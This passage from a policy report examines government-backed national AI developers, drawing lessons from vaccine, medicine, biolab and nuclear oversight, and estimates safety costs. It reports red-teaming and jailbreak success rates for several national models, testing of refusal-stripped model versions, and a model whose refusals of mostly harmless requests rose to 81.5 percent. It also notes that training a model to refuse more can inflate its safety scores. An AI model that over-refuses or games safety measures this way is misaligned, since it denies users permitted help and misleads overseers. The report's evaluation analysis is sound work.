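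A competent regulator did not guarantee a competent manufacturer. Luter, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *An updated methodology to review developing-country vaccine manufacturer viability*, followed up 31 manufacturers, most of them originally state-owned, that an earlier study had assessed in 1997. They traced 27 and found that 23 were still making vaccines in 2016. Of these:

- 21 were in countries with a regulator that WHO considered functional;
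- 15 had factories that met good manufacturing practice, the standard rules for making medicines consistently;
- eight made a prequalified vaccine.

Some of the 23 may never have wanted to export, so the low number of prequalified manufacturers overstates the failure. But at least six had a factory that didn't meet the basic manufacturing rules, even though they had a functional regulator.

A manufacturer's size matters because quality control has large fixed costs. A factory needs trained staff, validated equipment and detailed records even if it makes few doses. The 1997 study suggested that a manufacturer needed a home market of at least 50 million people or equivalent exports, and Luter and colleagues think the minimum is now much higher. Yet *Expanding global vaccine manufacturing capacity* found that five of the 22 countries that have made prequalified vaccines have fewer than 15 million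 people: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cuba, Denmark and Sweden.

Exports can make up for a small home market, as they did for Sweden's carmakers. UNICEF buys for dozens of countries, and manufacturers can sell to it only if they pass inspection. This requirement, called prequalification, gave small countries' manufacturers a commercial reason to meet the standard, and the sales helped them pay for the work of meeting it.

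Prequalification did not keep every national producer in business. WHO estimated in 1997 that 55 countries made vaccines, and Milstien and colleagues name stricter regulation as one of the two main reasons the number fell. Some of the improvement in quality came from weak producers leaving the market. Even so, *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* reports that nearly all vaccine doses in national immunization programs are now of assured quality.

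Progress was slow, though. According to *The complexity and cost of vaccine manufacturing*, building a capable vaccine regulator can take years, if not decades. WHO now rates regulators by maturity level, and a country's vaccines are eligible for prequalification only if its regulatory system reaches level 3, meaning it is stable and well-functioning (*Regulatory Strengthening as a Pillar of Health System Resilience for Sustainable Immunization*). In August 2025, 39 agencies were on WHO's separate list of regulators that meet the highest international standards (WHO, 2025).

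### Domestic and imported medicines

Many ordinary medicines reach patients without this kind of international inspection. In surveys that test purchased medicines, the results for domestic production are less consistent.

*A cross-sectional analysis of falsified, counterfeit and substandard medicines* found that 18.7 percent of domestic samples in one lower-middle-income country failed quality tests, compared with 6.1 percent of imports. *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines* reports that a WHO survey found the same pattern in several African countries. But *Evaluation of the Quality of Artemisinin-Based Antimalarial Medicines* found opposite patterns in neighboring Ghana and Togo. In Ghana, 92 percent of domestic malaria medicines and 76 percent of imports failed, while in Togo the figures were 56 percent and 78 percent. Most imports failed in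 both countries, so buying abroad offers little protection if nobody keeps bad imports out.

A large national industry doesn't guarantee quality either. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* tested medicines sold in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. The failure rate was 28.9 percent for generic medicines made in Nigeria and 23.3 percent for those made in India, whose drug industry is among the world's largest. It was 15.3 percent for China and 15.0 percent for Kenya, which has a much smaller industry. These figures cover only medicines sold in those three countries, and the manufacturers' products elsewhere may be better or worse.

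Indonesia's medicine market is fragmented, with 112 registered versions of a single strength of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues (2024), in *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, tested 1,274 samples of five drugs from 72 manufacturers based in Indonesia. Of these samples, 8.2 percent were substandard, but the figure fell to 4.4 percent when each product was weighted by its sales. Most failures were close to the permitted limits. By the weighted measure, only 0.5 percent of samples missed the limits by more than 10 percentage points.

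The drop from 8.2 to 4.4 percent means that products with small sales failed more often. This fits the idea that small producers are less safe, but doesn't prove it, because a large company can make a brand that sells poorly. The survey also deliberately bought a lot of cefixime, an antibiotic with a small market and a high failure rate. For amoxicillin, which is much more widely used, weighting by sales reduced the failure rate by only 13 percent.

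Pisani and colleagues could not afford to test for impurities, and Indonesia's regulator did not commonly do so either. The regulator tested more than 13,000 samples in 2021, but its routine checks in 2021 and 2022 missed lethal contaminants in children's syrups. Even an active regulator with agreed tests can miss a fatal danger that those tests don't cover.

### Laboratories and reactors

The COVID-19 pandemic led many governments to want their own biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which handle lethal, contagious viruses with few or no effective treatments, such as Ebola. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that nine countries had announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the pandemic began, and that five of these countries had never had one. Worldwide, it counted 69 such laboratories in 27 countries, including 18 that were planned or under construction. About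 half of those with a known size had less floor space than a tennis court.

The report also scores each country out of 48 on its rules for handling pathogens safely, securing them and overseeing risky research. Of the eight Asian countries planning new laboratories, Japan, Taiwan, China, Singapore and Kazakhstan scored between 30 and 38, India and the Philippines scored 11, and Saudi Arabia scored 3. Countries planning new laboratories don't always have weak rules, but several governments announced theirs before they had an adequate legal framework. King's College London points out that they could still pass better laws before the laboratories open.

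A high score doesn't show that a country's laboratories are safe, because countries get points for having laws whether or not their laboratories obey them. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69 percent of them due to workers' procedural errors. But accident data can't show which countries are safer either, because there is no general duty to report accidents, and a country that reports them honestly can look more dangerous than one that hides them.

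Some of the best-known accidents happened in countries with extensive rules. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly. In 2007, a damaged wastewater pipe at a British high-containment site caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Inexperience in a national program does not explain either accident.

The lack of rules is clearest in Africa. Of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, one level below BSL-4, 32 have no biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. Foreign partners provided expertise for some of the continent's laboratories, so foreign help in building a laboratory doesn't ensure that outsiders will inspect it. Few laboratories use the international standard for managing biological risks. Garbuglia and colleagues recommend an independent international auditor, which the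 field still lacks.

Nuclear power has a better-developed procedure for newcomers. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments to work in three stages: study whether to commit to nuclear power, prepare to order a plant, then build it. The preparations include laws, trained staff and an independent regulator. The United Arab Emirates set up its regulator in 2009, three years before construction began. It ordered four reactors of one South Korean design, which let the regulator concentrate its expertise.

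But a standard design can't replace a strong regulator. The Soviet Union built more than a dozen reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The agency's expert group later blamed the accident on design faults, poor safety practices and an ineffective regulatory system. The Soviet program was very large, so small scale can't have been the cause. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether newcomers that follow the agency's advice are safer, and the Emirati plant has been running only since 2020.

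### What carries over to AI

The smallpox campaign is the most encouraging precedent for small AI developers. WHO had no legal power over the laboratories making the vaccine, but their vaccine got better once outsiders tested it and showed them how to improve it. If AI safety methods are as easy to share, a national developer won't have to invent its own. The campaign also showed how unreliable a producer's own tests can be.

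Prequalification would be harder to copy because it depended on UNICEF, a buyer that manufacturers wanted to sell to, and sovereign AI developers have no equivalent. A government could refuse to pay for a model until outsiders had tested it, but it may also want to launch the model quickly to show off its new industry. Luter and colleagues stress that a vaccine regulator has to be independent of political and corporate interference, and a national AI regulator would face the same pressures.

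AI also lacks an agreed pass mark, even though it has independent testers. The smallpox vaccine had one, 100 million pocks per milliliter, and laboratories in different countries could reproduce the result. Vaccine inspectors also had decades to develop their methods for products that changed slowly, whereas AI models change every few months.

Medicine is a poor guide to misuse, because a substandard antibiotic is dangerous when it fails, while an AI model can be dangerous when it works well for someone who wants to cause harm. The closest parallel is dual-use research, meaning peaceful biology that others could use to make a weapon. Even countries with good laboratory rules had done little to oversee it. Of the 27 countries in the King's College London report, only Canada scored high on this oversight. France scored one out of ten, despite a perfect score for biosecurity, which covers protecting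 pathogens from theft and misuse.

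## How many new AI developers national programs have created

CNAS's index is the closest thing to a census of sovereign AI programs, but it counts projects rather than developers. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of the 184 in the first half of 2026.

The starting date of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) makes the rise in projects look steeper than it was. Its methodology includes only projects that were new, or received new AI investment, after the start of December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, so the count had to be close to zero a month later. The growth since then is real, though, as governments launched more projects in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024.

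Most of the recent growth is in data centers and computing schemes. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Some users will train models, but many will do other work. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative, for example, has a grant of about $4.2 million and hopes to serve about 100 users in its first year. They may train models, run existing ones or analyze large datasets, so it would be hard to count the initiative itself as a new AI developer.

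Projects are also unevenly spread across countries. Ten countries joined the index in the first half of 2026, all of them lower- or middle-income, but about 70 percent of the new projects came from countries that already had one. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project. Investment is even more concentrated, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90 percent of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. These investment totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they are a rough guide at best.

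Even a project to build a model may not add a developer. CNAS counts model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money, including some that governments have announced but not begun. It lists a cross-border consortium once, however many organizations belong to it, but gives a region such as Catalonia its own entry. It excludes the United States and China.

### From model projects to developers

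Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the models. It uses the January 2026 index, which listed 139 projects, 50 of them language models.

| How the project builds its model | Projects | Share of all 50 | Share of the 40 that disclose a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 17 | 34% | 42.5% |
| On an open-weight base model | 19 | 38% | 47.5% |
| Both | 4 | 8% | 10% |
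| Undisclosed | 10 | 20% | |

Some of the 23 projects that used a base model used more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen for five. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but one more did in each quarter of that year. Among the 2025 projects was K2-Think, a flagship model from the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. Mistral gained no new projects after February 2025, even though European governments discussed AI sovereignty for much of that year.

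By June 2026, CNAS had counted about 63 model projects, of which 21, or about a third, were built from scratch. Its August commentary put the from-scratch share at about 40 percent, which would be about 25 projects. The two figures probably treat mixed or undisclosed projects differently. Other shares also depend on which projects are counted. The 14 projects built on Llama are 56 percent of the 25 with a named base model in June, but only 22 percent of all model projects.

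The index still allows a rough estimate of how many organizations train models because of state support. It includes 21 projects that train from scratch, 25 that build on a named base model, and about 17 whose method is unknown. If half of the unknown projects also train from scratch, as about half of the others do, the total is around 30. That is probably too high, because a government that has paid for a from-scratch model usually wants people to know it was trained from scratch.

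Some of these developers would exist without state support. SK Telecom obtained its own processors to train A.X K1, although the government supported the project. LG AI Research, another Korean developer with government backing, was already presenting version 4.0 of its EXAONE model a month after the government launched its national program. State support matters more elsewhere. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes national models as joint work by universities, research institutes and companies, funded by various mixes of public and private money. Many of these partners are old institutions that might never have trained a large model without public money.

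After allowing for developers that already existed, perhaps 15 to 25 organizations or consortia outside the United States and China train models from scratch because a government supports them. Another 35 or so projects adapt someone else's model. The first figure depends on guesses about undisclosed projects and about what companies would have done without government support. Checking every project could easily change it by five or more.

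Few of the from-scratch developers work at a large scale. About two-thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, which leaves seven to ten projects with larger models. By comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but they roughly indicate how much computing power a developer can afford.

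### What takes the place of the tariff

The formula for a carmaker's smallest viable output also gives the number of customers, q, that an AI developer needs to break even:

q = F / (p(1 + t) − c).

Here F is the yearly cost of training models, c is the cost of running a model for one more customer, p is the price of a foreign alternative, and t is the protection local developers get. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it costs money because every answer uses electricity and processor time.

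If a foreign developer gives away the weights of an equally good model, any company with a data center can offer it for little more than it costs to run, so p falls to about c. Without protection, the denominator is then zero, and no number of customers can repay the cost of training. A local developer then needs a better product, a buyer who prefers local suppliers, or a government that covers its costs.

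Suppose running a model costs $10 a month per office worker, and a rule that public offices must buy local models lets a developer charge $15. If training costs $60 million a year, the developer breaks even with one million workers. A strict procurement rule can therefore protect local developers as a tariff would, but only in the part of the market the rule covers.

In August 2026, South Korea's government chose three consortiums from six applicants to offer free AI services to the whole population (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The consortiums, led by SK Telecom, the telecoms company KT and the internet company Kakao, will share 512 advanced Nvidia processors this year and later get help with the cost of running the service nationwide. This gives them users they might not have won by charging for the service. The policy is milder than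 a tariff because Koreans remain free to use other services, though it costs the treasury money.

Data-location rules, which require a country's data to stay inside its borders, protect local data centers much more than local developers. A hospital can comply by running Meta's Llama on site. A government can also comply while using a foreign supplier. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud keeps government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it. Chatham House found that mistrust of American data governance pushes middle powers toward domestic computing and sovereign clouds, but also toward open-source models, which may come from abroad.

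Subsidized computing lowers F. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, a research center at George Washington University, says some governments reserve it for domestic companies. This gives those companies an advantage over foreign competitors. But computing time is scarce, so a new developer gets processors only if officials agree to provide them.

The main difference from cars is that foreign models stay available. Argentines in the 1960s could avoid an expensive local car only by paying a large duty on an import or going without. If a national model is poor, a company can usually ignore it and use a foreign one, so most of the waste falls on taxpayers. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization in London, argues that building open models from scratch is often an inefficient use of resources for middle powers.

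That availability isn't guaranteed. An order like the one of June 2026 can remove a foreign competitor overnight, as an import ban would. Such an order doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, but developers can stop releasing new ones. Meta said its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach to Qwen. Chavez thinks tighter supply could lead some countries to train their own models instead of adapting foreign ones. If so, decisions by the US government and by companies such as Meta and Alibaba may create more national developers than any trade barrier.

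### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea tried to avoid backing too many developers by making them compete for support. In June 2025 it launched a national project to build AI models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate some after each evaluation.

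The government eliminated two of the five competitors, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. It then held an extra selection round to fill a vacant place and admitted a startup, Motif Technologies, which brought the field to four. It eliminated Motif in August.

Motif was eliminated even though its model scored highest on the most widely used test in the contest, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The science ministry itself said that Motif's model was the best from any country outside the United States and China.

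The scoring rules explain how Motif lost. Benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, compared with 5 on user evaluations. Motif's large lead on the international test was therefore worth at most 4 points. The ministry said Motif had lost ground on usability and practical application. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, but in October only the other three teams were still in the contest.

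The three remaining teams in Korea's program now get more help. According to Ahn (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a ministry official estimated that renting each team's processors for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million). That is more than 100 times the minimum public contribution for a model project in the CNAS index, so by this measure Korea is funding serious developers.

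However, losing the contest ends a team's subsidy but does not close the company. Motif still has its model, and the vice minister in charge said the company could apply to other government programs. KT and Kakao were never among the teams in the contest, but the free public service now supports both. The contest concentrates its money on fewer developers, while other programs fund developers outside it.

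A second, much larger program may change the outcome. From March 2027, the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on frontier models, with 3.9 trillion won going to 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors and 800 billion won to training data. Participating companies must match the public investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The public money is about 40 times what the ministry is spending on processors for the three teams this half-year.

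The ministry says it will still choose two finalists in the original contest in February. It says it needs the second program because of the speed of progress abroad, especially after Claude Mythos, and because of cybersecurity threats. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both programs are needed, because companies and public bodies would probably choose a Korean frontier model over the contest's winners. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for datasets and other resources.

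The government had considered putting the frontier work into a single new company but had not decided to do so by the end of September. If the contest's finalists join the frontier program, Korea could end up with one or two well-funded developers. If other companies win the new money, Korea will have more developers than it planned for, each working toward a target that has changed since 2025.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

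Mergers reduce the number of developers more directly. In April 2026, the Canadian company Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, one of the national champions of 2023, announced that they would merge. Cohere (2026) said the two would pool engineers and computing power to develop frontier models faster. They signed a binding agreement in September and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved it.

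Cohere and Aleph Alpha called their deal a merger, but a source told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, the smaller company. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have more than 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research center at Aleph Alpha's old base in Heidelberg (BetaKit, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). A headquarters in each country makes it easier for both governments to treat the company as their own. Germany's digital minister predicted that the deal would create a "global AI champion", and Canada's government is putting money into the company.

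That investment is part of a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (about €4.7 billion), led by Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reports that the round values Cohere at 35.7 billion Canadian dollars. Schwarz was already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha and wants to offer Cohere's models on its own cloud service. So a private investor with a commercial interest in both companies helped cause the consolidation, and the two governments accepted it.

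The merger removes less duplication than it seems to. According to Sacra, an investment-research company, Aleph Alpha had already moved from building broad language models to making specialized applications for businesses and governments. Competition had pushed it out of the most expensive part of the business. The merger is also a single case, and many of the organizations in the CNAS index would be harder to buy. A consortium of public universities, for example, has no shareholders who can sell it.

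### China's crowded market

China is an example of governments subsidizing any developer that enters the market. Since 2023, companies there have had to register AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. Qian studied more than 6,000 of these registrations in *China's AI Landscape* and found that dozens of cities pay companies for each model they register, usually between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000). Some also give companies vouchers for computing time.

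These payments can be large compared with the cost of a model. MiniMax, a leading Chinese startup, reported spending about $535,000 to rent computing power for its M1 model, not including salaries and earlier research. For a simpler model, a reward at the top of the range could cover the whole cost before the developer had any customers. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on at least 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), about a thousandth of what SK Telecom used to train A.X K1.

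The result was a very large number of models. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) counted 1,509 Chinese models among the 3,755 large models released worldwide by July 2025. Other counts are much lower. Beijing's city government said in January 2026 that its more than 200 registered models made up 30 percent of the national total, which implies about 700 nationwide (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*). Qian's larger set of records includes individual services and companies that only run someone else's model. Qian points out that local officials use these counts as a sign of innovation, so both officials and companies have a reason to inflate them.

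With at least 100 language models competing for users and revenue, analysts expected many of the developers to fail, as Pan reported in *China’s crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout*. Part of that shakeout has since happened. Qian found that leading developers registered fewer new models in 2025, as the success of DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out that January, shifted competition from quantity to quality. The well-known startup 01.AI turned to building business tools, mainly on DeepSeek's models. In *China's AI model race tightens into a three-way contest*, Digitimes describes a market where the rising cost of computing, capital and skilled staff favors a few companies. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) has a broader count, with at least seven Chinese developers that have formidable systems.

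China therefore had far too many entrants and still produced several strong developers. This is closer to Japan's experience with cars than Argentina's because China's home market, like Japan's, is big enough for several large companies. China also had a domestic competitor that gave its product away, which Argentina's protected car market lacked. Smaller countries can copy China's subsidies, but they would still lack a home market of that size.

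### Mostly data centers and adapted models

The number of new developers that national programs have created depends on what counts as a developer. The programs have added dozens since late 2022 if adapting a foreign model is enough, but probably only 15 to 25 if a developer has to train its own models. Fewer than ten of those work on a large scale. Data centers have grown much faster than either group. The evidence supports a modest increase in serious developers, well short of the crowding in the Argentine and Chilean car industries.

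Small developers can build strong models. The vice minister described Motif as a company with a small research staff, yet it made the best-scoring model outside the United States and China. A month later, BetaKit named Cohere and France's Mistral as the only leading AI labs outside those two countries. Ranking developers by money and customers produces a different list from ranking them by test scores, but the typical project in the CNAS index doesn't dominate either list.

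The number of new developers could still rise quickly. CNAS finds that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year. Regional and city governments have also begun their own programs. Bavaria, Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Sarawak and Ulsan launched six projects in the first half of 2026, as many as all such governments had launched in the previous three years. Models for particular industries are appearing too, including one for shipbuilding in South Korea and one for finance in Taiwan. Most of these newcomers will probably adapt an existing model, because few regions or industries could afford training runs like those South Korea is funding.

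## What safety work costs and what small developers do

Some safety work costs about the same whether an AI developer has a thousand users or a billion. This puts small developers at a disadvantage, as the cost of tooling did for small carmakers. A serious safety program has five main parts, each with some costs that are mostly fixed and others that grow with the number of users.

| Part of the program | Mostly fixed costs | Growing costs |
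|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers | Experts, test design, simulated networks | Stronger models need harder tests |
| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of the model | A first set of attacks and a way to grade the answers | Each language, type of input and new version needs its own tests |
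| Safeguards | Training examples and filters | Filters use computing power on every request |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Security staff and access controls | A more valuable model attracts more capable thieves |
| Monitoring after release | Software and a team to detect misuse | More users create more to watch |

Once someone has built a test, running it can be very cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt by a model at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. Building the network and hiring people who can interpret the result is more expensive, and costs a developer with one model as much as a developer with twenty.

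Open-weight developers can avoid some of these costs, but only by giving up the protection that money would buy. Once a developer publishes its weights, it no longer needs to guard them from theft, but it also can't monitor how people use their copies. The Swiss developers of Apertus make users accept a use policy before downloading the model, which lets the team send them updates but not detect misuse.

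Developers can also share fixed costs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that in-house red teams suit organizations with enough resources, and suggested that specialists from different organizations could do some red teaming together.

### How many developers a budget can support

Suppose governments have a total budget of B for AI developers and divide it equally among n of them. Each developer gets B/n and spends a share s of it on safety. If adequate safety work costs S, each can afford it only if sB/n is at least S, which means

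n ≤ sB/S.

In an illustrative case, developers split a $1 billion budget evenly, each spends 5 percent of its share on safety, and adequate safety work costs $10 million per developer. The budget then covers adequate safety work at five developers. With ten, each would have only $5 million for safety.

Developers publish little about what they spend on safety, so the $10 million figure for adequate work is a guess. It would pay for 20 specialists at $250,000 each, with $5 million left for computing, security and outside testers. The same $50 million budget would support 50 developers if adequate work cost only $1 million each, but only one if it cost $50 million. Whether there are too many developers therefore depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

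A developer that spends 5 percent of its budget on safety needs a total budget of $200 million to spend $10 million on safety. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models*, Brazil set aside $200 million for a national model, and Bulgaria's government invested $100 million in BgGPT, a model trained mostly on Bulgarian text. Many projects have far smaller budgets.

| Project | Public money | 5 percent of it |
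|---|---|---|
| Brazil's national model | $200 million | $10 million |
| Bulgaria's BgGPT | $100 million | $5 million |
| One team in South Korea's contest (processors for six months) | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Taiwan's TAIDE | $7.4 million | $370,000 |
| Smallest model project that CNAS counts | $250,000 | $12,500 |

These amounts are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods and kinds of spending, but the gap is very large. On the assumptions above, Taiwan's share would pay for one or two specialists for a year, and the smallest project could hire one for less than three weeks.

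A small budget can cover many more developers if they share costs. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million pays for tests and tools that every developer could use, and only $2 million is specific to each model. If the developers pay the $8 million together, the same $1 billion supports 21 of them, because 8 + (21 × 2) = 50. Without sharing, each would have to spend 21 percent of its budget on safety to get the same result.

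The formula also assumes that every developer needs the same amount of safety work. A model that can barely write working code doesn't need a month of testing by professional hackers. The projects with the least money tend to build the weakest models, so their shortfall may be less serious than the table suggests. But someone has to test a model to find out how weak it is, and even a weak model can give bad medical advice.

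### What national developers test

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of safety testing at a national developer. In South Korea, SK Telecom describes its tests in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on the successor to A.X K1, and KT describes its own in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). *K2-Think* (2025) and *K2-V2* (2025) describe models from the United Arab Emirates.

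| Model | Safety tests | Who ran them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Public benchmarks, plus manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian | The developers, one security company and two government bodies | Nothing serious enough to block release |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 224 adversarial prompts in Korean | SK Telecom, with OpenAI's GPT-5 grading the answers | 12.1% of attacks succeeded, or 33.9% when the model reasoned at length |
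| Mi:dm 2.0 (South Korea) | Korean prompts using more than 30 attack techniques, plus benchmarks and human evaluation | KT | The developers consider it robust |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | 14,700 samples from 72 datasets | The developers | Over 95% safe in most categories |
| K2-Think (UAE) | Four groups of tests, including harmful requests and conversations | The developers | 0.75 out of 1, with a weakness to indirect attacks |

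The Swiss team tests every candidate model by hand, and a single serious finding can stop a release. Anyone can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the team also makes and tests versions of each candidate that no longer refuse. These versions produced realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but in the cases the team examined, none was complete enough to follow at home or added anything to what is already on the web. The team did not test whether the models help with making biological or nuclear weapons, partly because the equipment or components needed are hard to get. It considers such tests important mainly for frontier models.

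Outside testers also received the versions without refusals. Two of the three, Spiez Lab and the Cyber-Defence Campus, belong to Switzerland's defense department. Spiez Lab assessed weapons knowledge. The third, the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, found that the model was of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models. State-backed developers may have an advantage here, because governments already employ many of the necessary experts, while few startups could ask a government weapons laboratory for help.

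Xu and colleagues also say they ran out of time to add a benchmark on how the model relates to its users, and that they did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. They left out their manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they could not be sure the tests measured the right thing.

Several of the weakest results were in Serbian, which the team had included as a less common language with a different alphabet. The model consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages, but not in Serbian. Automated tests can miss such problems. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the first version's scores for crime and misuse differed by less than six points across 12 languages, including Serbian. The two versions were tested differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to pay native speakers to try a model.

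Apertus 1.5 is still fairly easy to manipulate. On a standard benchmark, the smaller of its two versions complied with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests and 31.5 percent of those in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Xu and colleagues say the main defense against malicious use is the model's limited ability. This is reasonable for a weak model, but the defense shrinks as the model improves.

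Making the model more cautious also made it less useful. Early in the final stages of training, the smaller version refused 3.6 percent of requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. By the end it refused 81.5 percent, although some of these requests did deserve a refusal. A developer can raise a model's safety score by teaching it to refuse more, which takes less work than teaching it which requests are actually dangerous.

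SK Telecom made rapid progress from A.X K1 to A.X K2. Most of its test prompts were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several messages. When the models answered without reasoning at length, 59.4 percent of these attacks succeeded against A.X K1 and 12.1 percent against A.X K2. A.X K2 also did better than Qwen3.5, a model from the much larger Alibaba, which had a rate of 21.9 percent. When the models reasoned at length, A.X K2's rate rose to 33.9 percent overall and 52.6 percent on prompts about malicious use, while Qwen3.5's overall rate stayed at about 21 percent.

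SK Telecom wrote the prompts itself, in Korean, so the test may favor its own model. Even so, the drop from A.X K1 suggests that a national developer can greatly improve its ordinary safeguards in one generation. The Emirati developers also reported an improvement within months, as K2-V2 outperformed K2-Think when they ran the same tests on both. But these tests measure how often a model complies, and it takes experts to find out how much damage someone could do with its answers.

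Older models did worse when outsiders tested them. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined ten harmful questions with 75 jailbreak templates and tried all 750 combinations on each model. The jailbreaks worked 15.6 percent of the time on Meta's small Llama 3 model, and between 32.2 and 73.6 percent of the time on models from companies that mainly serve their home countries. Two of these models, Thailand's Typhoon and Sweden's Nordic-Llama3, had no documented safety measures and were more vulnerable than the Llama model that their developers had adapted.

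Chae and colleagues used only one method of attack, and other methods might produce a different ranking. Percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because each study used its own prompts and grading. Even so, the studies suggest that a small developer can afford benchmarks and a few hundred adversarial prompts. Tests that need weapons experts or professional hackers are harder to pay for, and Switzerland was able to run them partly because its government already had the experts.

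### Mistral's place in the AI Safety Index

France's Mistral is the only company from outside the United States and China in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. It got an F in five of the six areas and a D- in the sixth, information sharing. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

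The reviewers advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. They also criticized its leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. Writing and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why Mistral has not published a full one.

A company's resources don't explain the rest of the ranking well either. xAI, which has far more money than Mistral, also failed, with a score of 0.65, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese company, scored 0.88. The reviewers attributed much of the Chinese companies' scores to China's regulations. But Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI safety, so strict laws don't guarantee a good grade.

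Ten of the index's 37 indicators cover information sharing, so a company that does safety work without describing it will score badly. The grades also don't reflect anything Mistral has done since June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

### Racing to be first

A developer can also neglect safety because it is in a hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

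Each team has a capability k, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m. Each then chooses a level of caution x between 0 and 1. The team with the highest k − x wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability x and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's safe win as much as its own when e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

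If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends only on the top two. The second team will cut its caution until winning is no better than letting the leader win. If the leader's caution is x, that point is x(1 − e). To stay ahead, the leader can't be more cautious than its lead in capability, d, allows:

x = d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's caution is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a stronger competitor enters and cuts the lead to 0.15, the chance rises to 75 percent.

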